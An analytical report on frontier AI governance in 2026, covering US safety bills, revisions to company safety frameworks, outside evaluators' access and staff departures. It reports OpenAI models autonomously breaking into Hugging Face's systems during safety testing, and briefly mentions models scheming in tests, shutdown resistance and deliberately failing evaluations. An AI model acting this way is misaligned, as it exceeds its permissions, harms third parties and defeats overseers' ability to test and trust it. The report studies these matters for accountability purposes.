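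Anthropic's draft bill, which it had been circulating to lawmakers, leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, found it weaker than the FRONTIER Act as it then stood. The draft required outside evaluators but let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court, which would have owed no deference to the department or the evaluators. The draft required the court to weigh the harm of a ban to the company and its users, but did not require it to weigh the harm of letting the model go ahead. It also overrode state laws on frontier AI and gave the department no power to set standards later. Hashim credited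 it with good provisions on company security and on the risks of automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills that were in Congress by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

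| Proposal | Who tests | Who sets safety standards | How the government could stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's leaked draft, October 2026 | Outside evaluators that certify themselves | Nobody | By persuading a federal court |
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal standards | Power to block |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | The regulator, through licensing | By refusing the approval every release would need |
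| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The government | Power to block, and emergency orders to halt |

MONITOR would reverse the burden of proof by barring companies from releasing an advanced model until the regulator approved it. Hashim and colleagues remark that this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, which suggests that companies already seek something like permission. The SAFE AI Act goes furthest in other respects. It would require models to be tested before a company used them internally as well as before release, make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It is also the only one of the three bills with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, who joined two Democrats in announcing an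 outline on November 19 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). None of the bills has passed, and Trump has resisted calls for new safety rules.

Amodei's position also moved, at least in public. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published in November, he called for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. A company would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Blocking training goes further than blocking a release, and it would matter most if the danger came from a model that a company used only internally. The essay's proposals are much stronger than those in the draft bill Anthropic had been circulating a month earlier. The company may have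 changed its mind under criticism, or its chief executive may want stronger rules than its lobbyists thought they could get.

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, had called the November plan "regulatory capture". The term describes a regulator that serves the industry it oversees. The charge here is that a leading company asks for expensive rules because it can afford them and its challengers cannot. A firm with hundreds of safety researchers can accommodate resident evaluators, and a waiting period does less harm to a company that is already ahead.

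The usual answer to the charge of capture is that the rules would apply only to the largest developers, as SB 53 does through its revenue threshold. That protects small companies, but not a large rival trying to catch up. A better answer is that a power to block dangerous training would first affect whoever trains the most capable model, and in 2026 that has often been Anthropic. People with no stake in the company have also asked for binding rules, including most of the groups that signed the September letter. The same charge applies to the Accord, the alternative Sacks praised, under which companies write their own standards, hire their own auditors and answer to nobody outside. If capture means that an industry controls its own oversight, the Accord involves more of it than what Amodei's essay proposes.

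The charge fits Anthropic's October draft better. That draft would have let evaluators certify themselves and given the regulator no power to write standards, leaving the companies in control with a federal law to point to. Capture could also happen under the stronger bills, though more slowly, because a new regulator would probably have to recruit many of its testers from AI companies and the research groups around them, as the British government did in 2023.

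The SAFE AI Act also has a timing problem. The commerce secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model, but most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months. If the safety standards are among them, the government would have the power to stop a model during that time but no agreed standard for deciding when to use it.

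## What companies promised to do about bad results, and how the promises changed

Until Congress passes one of these bills, companies' main duties to act on bad evaluation results come from their own safety frameworks, which they can rewrite.

Frameworks rely on if-then rules. The company names a capability threshold, says how its evaluators would detect that a model had reached it, and promises a response. For example, if a model can help a novice make a known biological weapon, the company will not release it until safeguards block that help. The company makes the promise early because the decision will be harder once it has a finished model, impatient customers and a rival about to launch, and the promise is worth little if the company rewrites it then.

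METR introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve companies that have since published one. The first three came from Anthropic in 2023, OpenAI in 2023 (*Preparedness Framework (Beta)*) and Google DeepMind in May 2024 (summarised in AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*). The table compares what these three companies first promised on biological weapons with what they promised in later versions, which are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

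| Company | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | If access to a model would "substantially increase the risk of deliberately-caused catastrophic harm", add protections; if they are not ready, "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" | If a model can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use such weapons, "maintain or improve on" existing protections, without guarantees |
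| OpenAI | If a model gives "meaningfully improved assistance that enables anyone with basic training" to create a threat, do not release it until safeguards bring the risk down to "medium" | If a model gives novices meaningful help with a known threat, release it only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Google DeepMind | If a model can significantly help a non-expert develop a known threat, add protections; if they are not ready, hold back release or development, or add protocols such as closer testing | Release a model widely only after an internal body approves a written argument that it is safe enough |

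Companies changed their promised responses more than their descriptions of the danger. OpenAI had promised to rescore each model with its safeguards on and release only those that scored "medium" or lower. Now OpenAI itself has to judge whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an assessment from 2025, found the new structure more sensible and welcomed its attention to misaligned models used inside the company. But it concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because the sections on safeguards rarely specified how sure OpenAI had to be.

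OpenAI's first version also promised that qualified, independent third parties would audit its evaluations. The second promised outside testing only where OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and the testing is feasible.

### A record of the revisions

Anthropic has revised its framework eight times and published a list of changes with most of the revisions. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current on December 2. Google DeepMind has issued three revisions, according to the dated list in its *Frontier Safety*. OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025. The next table covers the changes that affected a threshold or a response.

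| Date | Change | Direction | How near models were | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024, Anthropic 2.0 | Autonomous replication leads to more tests, no longer to stronger protections | Loosened | Not stated | The ability, at the level first chosen, did not need those protections |
| Feb 2025, Google 2.0 | Deceptive alignment added; autonomy no longer a separate category | Mixed | Not stated | New research |
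| Mar 2025, Anthropic 2.1 | Threshold added for help to state weapons programmes; promise to define each level's tests in advance dropped | Mixed | Under two months before the first model to need the next level of protection | The promise added "unnecessary complexity" |
| Apr 2025, OpenAI 2 | Persuasion dropped; top cyber threshold made easier to reach | Mixed | Recent models at "medium" for persuasion, one level below a block on release | Persuasion did not meet the criteria for severe harm |
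| May 2025, Anthropic 2.2 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Loosened | Eight days before Anthropic first applied the standard | The feared attacks did not depend on insider theft |
| Sept 2025, Google 3.0 | Harmful manipulation and resistance to shutdown added | Tightened | Some models had schemed in test scenarios | New threats |
| Feb 2026, Anthropic 3.0 | Promise to pause dropped; regular risk reports added | Dropped | Two weeks after Anthropic called an AI research threshold hard to rule out | Competition and weak regulation |
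| Apr 2026, Anthropic 3.1 | AI research threshold counts faster progress, not more productive researchers | Narrowed | Close | Clarity |
| Apr 2026, Google 3.1 | More capability levels and a higher security standard | Tightened | Not stated | Not stated |
| May 2026, Anthropic 3.3 | Threshold for novel weapons reworded | Mixed | Still below it in November, in Anthropic's judgement | To "better track the threat model" |
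| July 2026, Anthropic 3.4 | Steady progress no longer counts towards the AI research threshold, however much of it AI contributes | Narrowed | Anthropic declared it met four months later | The old wording was hard to apply |

All three companies demoted autonomous replication, the danger that METR first became known for testing. Anthropic turned its threshold into a "checkpoint", Google dropped the separate category, and OpenAI moved the ability to a list of subjects for further research. Anthropic said it had chosen the original threshold to have something in place while it learned more about the threat.

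OpenAI and Google made opposite decisions about persuasion. OpenAI's first framework rated a model "high" if it was as persuasive as "a country-wide change agent", meaning someone who can shift opinion across a nation. OpenAI later removed the category, saying that persuasion did "not fit the criteria for inclusion". Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* called this reason "entirely unpersuasive". Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported that Google added much the same danger to its own risk document five months later. The two companies were looking at similar models, so the evidence can't have forced OpenAI's decision.

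The change to Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold is harder to classify. In March 2025, a model met the threshold if it could "substantially uplift" a moderately resourced state programme. Since May 2026, it has had to be able to "functionally substitute" for one of the world's few leading specialists. Substituting for an expert is a higher bar than helping one, but the new wording applies to a well-funded team with recent PhDs, which is a lower bar than a state.

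### The threshold that Anthropic met

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has the longest history. It is meant to mark the point at which AI speeds up AI development so much that every other danger could arrive quickly. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the version of the threshold then in force, but acknowledged that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). It had already promised to write sabotage risk reports for its strongest new models without first confirming that they had crossed the threshold.

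The framework now puts the threshold at double the normal rate of progress. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times. Doubling what each researcher gets done might speed up progress by much less, because it is also limited by other things, such as computing power.

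The July revision dealt with a harder case, in which AI offsets a slowdown. Suppose that progress would have slowed to a gain of 3 a year without AI, but AI keeps it at 9. AI has then tripled the rate, although overall progress looks normal. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because the trend might continue without ever speeding up. The argument is reasonable, but it also excludes a situation in which the company's research depends heavily on AI.

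Anthropic nevertheless declared the threshold met on November 10, 2026, in an amendment to its share prospectus. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, concluded that that model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The framework allows both conclusions because it covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. A company trying to avoid the threshold could have waited until it observed a doubling.

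By then, Anthropic had to do less when a model reached the threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the February rewrite had turned some protections into recommendations for the whole industry. One was RAND's Security Level 4, which is meant to stop most attempts by leading states to steal a model. Anthropic does not promise to reach that level before continuing. Its own plan at this threshold is to fund ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical AI development work, test its models' alignment, improve its search for ways around its safeguards and publish the results.

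The outside review requirement has a similar gap. Anthropic must get an outside review when a risk report is heavily redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the AI research threshold. A declaration about future models does not settle whether any current model qualifies.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In its first framework, Anthropic measured risk against a world without advanced AI models, so other companies' conduct could not excuse its own. It wrote that the fact that other companies' models posed a danger "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to." In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, Anthropic described its protocols as ones "we are unilaterally adopting" and singled out the promise to pause as perhaps the most notable. It allowed one exception, for an extreme emergency such as a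 rogue state developing AI recklessly. In October 2024 it added a footnote that allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones.

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise to pause, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported. In its new framework, Anthropic argues that if one careful company stops while others go on, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. It also concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen".

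Three narrower commitments replaced the old one:

- If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- If every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, Anthropic will match or exceed their protections, and delay until it does.
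- If one competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could afford, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

None of these commits Anthropic to delay when several companies are close together and at least one is careless, the situation it gave as its reason for the change. In that situation, it promises only to "strongly consider" a pause. If it goes ahead mainly because rivals pose similar risks anyway, it must publish a comparison with them and get approval from both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to oversee its mission.

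OpenAI had adopted a clause about rivals ten months earlier. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reported that the company might change its requirements if another lab released a high-risk system without similar protections. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly admit that it was making an adjustment, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind has a milder version, which describes its security measures as fully effective only if the rest of the industry adopts them, according to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*.

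These clauses could reinforce one another. If one developer releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards, a second may weaken its own, and a third can then cite both to justify doing the same. OpenAI's conditions would slow that process if the company followed them. Anthropic's second commitment works in the opposite direction, becoming stricter as the other companies raise their standards, but it applies only when all of them are careful.

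People who followed the change disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. The Anthropic employee who led the rewrite argued in the essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if others did not adopt similar ones. The employee accepted that people had easily come to think the promise was binding, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". A commenter on another copy of the essay replied that Anthropic's staff had never described the policy as conditional in conversation, and that a company wanting a conditional policy could have written one. The 2023 documents mostly support the commenter. Anthropic did warn readers that it would revise the policy, but it also used the word "unilaterally" itself.

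Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers considered the commitments broken, and that some now thought no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. GovAI pointed out in Anthropic's defence that the company had not lowered any protection already in place. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on November 30 so that safety measures could keep up. Anthropic had given up its obligation to do something very similar nine months earlier.

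### Which revisions look like learning

A company that moves a threshold as its model nears it may be treating evaluations as a ritual, or it may be learning as it goes. Anthropic warned in 2023 that it was "building the airplane while flying it". A company that is learning should tighten its rules about as readily as it loosens them, and its reasons should concern the danger itself.

The demotion of autonomous replication looks like learning, as do Google's additions and two changes by Anthropic and OpenAI. In 2024 Anthropic dropped a fixed safety margin, which required its tests to give warning well before a model reached a threshold, because it had found that nobody could yet calculate the margin reliably. OpenAI changed its top cyber threshold, which once required a model to find and exploit serious flaws in all software and now requires it to do so for many well-defended systems. OpenAI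 used that threshold in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the threshold.

The changes of spring 2025 look worse. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define the tests for each safety level before training models that needed the level below. It withdrew that promise at the end of March 2025, and in May it narrowed its security standard eight days before first having to meet it. Its reasoning about insiders was substantive. Anthropic argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen because someone defeated the safeguards than because someone stole the model. But that was just as true in 2024, and Anthropic acted on it only when it was about to have to meet the standard.

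The February 2026 rewrite is the best evidence for the ritual hypothesis. Anthropic cited competition, the pressure that a promise made in advance is supposed to withstand. It did not argue that its models were safer than it had thought or that a pause would fail to reduce the risk from them. It also replaced a duty to stop with duties to report, much as Power's account of auditing would predict. However, Anthropic announced the change openly, faced criticism for it, and later declared that a threshold had been met when it could have kept interpreting the threshold in its own favour.

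Much of the tightening across the three companies added new dangers to the list, while the clearest loosening affected rules that Anthropic's next models were about to put to the test. Part of that contrast may arise because Anthropic explains its revisions in more detail than its competitors do, so outsiders can see more of the places where it loosened its rules. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judged Google's latest version an improvement, but found that it still relied on internal judgement with little accountability to outsiders.

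### Whether the companies kept their word

In October 2024, Anthropic reported four lapses from its first year under its safety policy. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, replaced some of the tests named in the policy without updating the policy, left basic elicitation methods out of some evaluations, and designed one set of tests without the required safety margin. It judged that all four posed minimal risk, which seems fair for the three-day delay but less so for the weak elicitation. Anthropic dealt with the late evaluations partly by extending the permitted interval between evaluations from three months to six.

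Anthropic has since met at least one goal early. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a promise to build, by January 2027, an internal system that finds ways around the company's biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. Anthropic set the goal and graded the result itself, declaring the goal complete on October 6, 2026, after comparing the system with several months of outside submissions.

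Jennifer Wang and colleagues made the most systematic outside check of whether companies kept their promises, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). Sixteen companies had made eight commitments to the Biden administration, on matters such as red-teaming, public reporting and the security of model weights. They turned these commitments into a detailed scoring rubric and gave credit only for conduct companies had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. The average for securing model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero on it.

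The scores measure what outsiders can confirm, so even a company with good security would score zero if it published no description of that security. The scores are useful for judging whether people have good reason to be reassured by a promise, but less useful for judging how safe a company is.

METR compared the twelve frameworks and found that they had much in common, including thresholds, security for model weights, conditions for halting development and some form of accountability. However, a company could include all of these elements and still keep none of its promises. METR had also inspired the documents it was comparing.

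The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI, asks a panel of experts to grade the companies. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, Meta and three Chinese developers grades in the D range. Those grades came before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The institute's campaigning is a reason to treat the grades with caution, but the ranking broadly matches what the companies have published about themselves.

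It is easier to check whether a safety report is missing than to verify the quality of a safety programme. In 2025, three companies released prominent models without publishing a safety report on release day.

| Model | Release | Safety report |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | February 2, 2025 | February 25, 2025 |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25, 2025, as an experimental version | First model card on April 16, 2025 |
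| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | April 14, 2025 | None |
| xAI Grok 4 | July 9, 2025 | August 20, 2025 |

OpenAI told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 needed no system card because it was not a frontier model. The next day it published its new framework, in which it promised to report its findings with each frontier release. Google likewise distinguished an experimental release from a full one, although the public could already use the model. Both companies chose the labels that determined whether they owed the public a report. California's SB 53 now gives companies less freedom to do this.

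### What departing staff said

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for twelve OpenAI launches, resigned after three and a half years at the company (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). In an essay published in The Atlantic on October 3, 2026, he argued that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and needed the rigour of a nuclear plant, and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He blamed the company's culture more than any missing rule, and told NPR that the "culture is broken" (Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026).

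His main argument was about what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, a form of trial and error in which the company releases a model, looks for problems and improves its safeguards in response. In a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), Robinson wrote that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were growing as systems became more capable. If he is right, the approach conflicts with OpenAI's framework, because if-then rules are meant to make the company act before anyone gets hurt, rather than after something goes wrong.

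OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices. Critics can say this is the method Robinson objected to. But he is one witness, and satisfied employees seldom write essays about their company's safety work. His job still gives his account more weight than most, because he saw how twelve sets of results became twelve public documents. His complaint is close to what Meyer and Rowan called decoupling.

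Anthropic has lost staff over safety too. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September 2026, warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. His charge is broader than Robinson's and harder to check against a particular promise.

Former employees can give such testimony only if their contracts allow it. In its framework, Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public, and it gives staff a way to report breaches of the policy anonymously. Robinson resigned from OpenAI after reports that the company had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Bot Mutiny found no reported connection between the resignation and the dismissals.

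## What outside evaluators are allowed to see, test and publish

Robinson could describe how OpenAI's safety reports came about because he had led the writing, but outside evaluators can describe only what a company has agreed to show them. Two evaluators may both truthfully say they tested a model before release, even if one spent three days sending it questions over the internet and the other spent four months inside the company reading training records.

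*Audit Cards* (2025) proposes, based on a survey of 28 earlier works, that every evaluation report state who the evaluators were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work.

### The parts of access

A company can grant or refuse each part of access separately, and each supports a different conclusion.

| Part of access | What it lets an evaluator conclude | The risk without it |
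|---|---|---|
| The exact version the company will release | How the product that customers get will perform | The result may not apply to the released model |
| Versions saved during training | When a behaviour appeared, and perhaps why | Harm during training or internal use comes before the test |
| Enough time and computing power | That a failure reflects more than a hasty set-up | A low score may come from weak elicitation |
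| A version with its safeguards removed | What the model is able to do | A refusal may hide an ability |
| The model's written reasoning | Whether it suspected a test or failed on purpose | Good behaviour may be a performance |
| Internal documents, monitoring records and staff | Whether the company follows its own procedures | The evaluator has to take the company's word |
| Freedom to publish | Nothing more, but other people can check the conclusion | Readers may see only the findings the company liked |

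Evaluators need access to the model both with and without its safeguards. Companies can make "helpful-only" versions, which answer even harmful requests. If a helpful-only version plans a cyberattack and the public version refuses, the evaluator learns that the model has the ability and that the safeguards blocked that request. An evaluator who sees only the refusal can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or would use it for someone who got around the safeguards.

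Extra time allows more attempts, but it helps more by letting evaluators improve the model's tools. Suppose an evaluator can run a task 200 times a day and every attempt fails. Three days of testing put the success rate below about 0.5% with 95% confidence (3 ÷ 600), and fifteen days put it below 0.1% (3 ÷ 3,000). Better tools can matter far more, as they did for GPT-4 Turbo in Project Naptime. Evaluators with three weeks can read the transcripts, find the tool that keeps crashing and build a better one, while those with three days mostly have to use the tools they brought.

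Some outside reviewers get no access before release, some get less than a week, and others get more than twenty working days. Long tests also burden companies, because their staff have to supervise the evaluators and a launch may have to wait.

### Early tests that were not audits

In early 2023, METR, then called ARC Evals, tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for autonomous replication. It found the early GPT-4 ineffective at replicating itself, but it could not train the model further on the relevant tasks. OpenAI then released a different version, with improvements in some of the abilities that had limited the earlier one. The test result was therefore weak evidence about the model the public got.

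Many people came to think of the group as an auditor anyway. Barnes wrote in 2024 that nobody should consider GPT-4 or Claude audited. The tests were informal pilots under non-disclosure agreements. ARC Evals had no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and nobody formally expected the findings to affect a release. METR's staff said that companies' willingness to share access and information limited this work more than METR's own capacity did. An organisation that wanted to lend companies legitimacy, or to gain some itself, would have had good reason not to correct the misunderstanding.

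Access to the right version improved over the next two years. OpenAI reported in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside testers of o3 had received early checkpoints (versions saved during training) and the final candidates for launch. But in TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR said that its tests of o3 had been more rushed than those of an earlier model, o1, and that it expected higher scores with more elicitation. It added that testing abilities before release was "not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself". OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

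OpenAI gave outside evaluators more access to GPT-5, released in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), groups testing for cyberattacks and biological dangers used versions with and without safeguards, and several organisations could read the model's reasoning directly to look for scheming or deliberate failure. In a note on independence in its GPT-5 report, METR warned readers that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text.

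### Who could approve a finding

OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers in November 2025, which deserves some credit because it exposed the terms to criticism. Evaluators needed written approval before publishing their work, which OpenAI said it checked for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The outputs of unreleased models were confidential, as was anything evaluators made from them. The contract terms were also confidential, so evaluators needed OpenAI's permission even to disclose these restrictions.

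Under the terms in one excerpt, researchers could publish results from any version that OpenAI had made available to the public. This exception is usually good enough, because an evaluator can repeat the test after launch and publish the result. But it doesn't cover unreleased models, so if an evaluator found something so alarming that OpenAI held the model back, OpenAI would still decide whether anyone heard about the finding. The same terms lifted confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then the company would have replaced the model several times.

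Outside evaluators changed OpenAI's methods in at least one case. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make it through further training. Few outside groups could have run an experiment of that size, so OpenAI spent several weeks showing evaluators its methods and results. It changed the final training process in response to their comments, then published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the rest. This account comes from OpenAI, but it is specific enough that the reviewers could dispute it.

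In its work with Anthropic, METR reviewed the company's safety arguments instead of testing its models. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what would be withheld from the public. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerned Claude Opus 4.6, included a synopsis of the redactions, giving readers an outsider's description of the evidence they could not see.

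METR was much more critical of another Anthropic document, which argued that catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* states, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR objected to the reasoning from the evidence to the safety claim, but did not say that the risk was high. Later that year, Anthropic gave METR more access. This counts against the ritual hypothesis on two of the five signs, because a qualified outsider with access to non-public material could check the reasoning and did not lose access for publishing a disagreement.

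### The terms of the Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, describes the widest exercise so far, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company let METR assess the risks from AI agents used inside the company and gave it access to the company's most capable internal models at the time, including their raw reasoning.

The companies kept a good deal of control over the report. Each approved which of its non-public information could appear, and each could withdraw without METR telling the public. METR also sometimes withheld claims unflattering to a company. In the opening summary, METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

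That assurance is useful for the four companies that stayed in, but it can't correct for silent withdrawal. Suppose an evaluator examines ten companies and finds serious problems at three. If two of those three withdraw, readers see eight companies, one with serious problems, and would put the rate at 12.5% instead of 30%, even though every published sentence is true. Nothing suggests that a company withdrew from METR's exercise, but readers would see the same report if one had.

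METR may have had to accept these terms to get four competitors to take part, and a report with gaps was more informative than none. METR also told readers about the terms, so they could discount the results accordingly.

Meanwhile, ordinary testing before a release was becoming harder. In July 2026, some testers told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*) that they now had days to study a model instead of weeks. Researchers often shared a single connection to the model with other testers and soon hit its usage limit. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed these problems to the fact that the work is voluntary. Because companies choose whether to let testers in, he said, "you have to stay on their good side". An evaluator in that position might soften a finding without being asked, and no redaction notice would reveal it.

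### The Hugging Face incident

That same month, OpenAI was safety-testing its models when they autonomously broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

Outside evaluators had mostly tested the final version of a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such a test could not have caught this incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn had made the broader point in July, in a remark quoted by Axios: "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm."

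Apollo also argued that many dangers depend on the procedures around a model as much as on the model. An evaluator who only sends prompts to a finished model can't find out whether the company monitors every place where staff use the model, or what it does when the monitoring flags something. Apollo had a business interest in this argument, since it was preparing to do deeper evaluations itself, but others had been making the same case for some time before the incident.

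Apollo Research has proposed giving evaluators more access through "training-run assessments". Evaluators would examine versions of a model saved at different points in training, the tasks it trained on, the signals that rewarded it, and how the developer responded to warning signs. If a finished model deceives its users, testing it may reveal the deception. The saved versions could show when the deception began, and the reward records might explain why.

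In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised "ongoing, employee-like access" for outside evaluators embedded in the company. In a passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), he said they would verify that the company kept to its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on September 12.

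Evaluators and researchers then tried to say what such access should include. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, set out five conditions:

- The evaluators are independent of the company, and no payment depends on what they find.
- Each company hosts several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree.
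- They can publish their findings and evidence and speak to the board. Redaction has a time limit and protects only intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety.
- The company can't retaliate over an unflattering finding.
- They have the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors, including private conversations with staff.

The signatories included the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Joy Buolamwini, whose Algorithmic Justice League campaigns against discrimination by AI systems. People from AI safety and AI ethics evidently agreed on the terms of access. Staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio also signed in a personal capacity, so some of those setting this standard for the companies work for organisations that would benefit from it.

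GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the same week, recommended continuous assessment with detailed reports at least every quarter. OpenAI published its own principles the next day. According to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), OpenAI wanted evaluators to challenge its safety cases, which are structured arguments that it is managing an activity's risks adequately. It also wanted time to fix problems before evaluators published them, and the right to ask for redactions. Security researchers commonly give software makers time for fixes because publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. That reasoning applies to a flaw in a safeguard, but much less to a finding that a safety case is badly argued.

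### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Less than three weeks after Altman's promise, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Wall Street Journal first reported the allegation that they had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said they had violated its protocols for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), OpenAI later accused them of a "significant breach of trust" and said it had acted after an investigation, not because they had raised safety concerns.

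Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied wrongdoing in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR in the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. According to the letter, the investigation had no precedent, OpenAI was writing the rules for it as the work went on, and Korbak made every effort to follow the rules in force at the time.

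Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, checked with his managers and understood that senior people supported the work. Wang had permission to use an executive's email for recruiting, and the IT department failed to remove her access when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. All three denied being the source of a leak to The Information, a technology news site.

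Outsiders can't settle this dispute because the evidence they would need is confidential. Both sides may also be partly right. If OpenAI was making up its rules during an emergency, a researcher could act in good faith and still do something the company regarded as an obvious breach. Companies also have legitimate secrets and must be able to dismiss people who reveal them.

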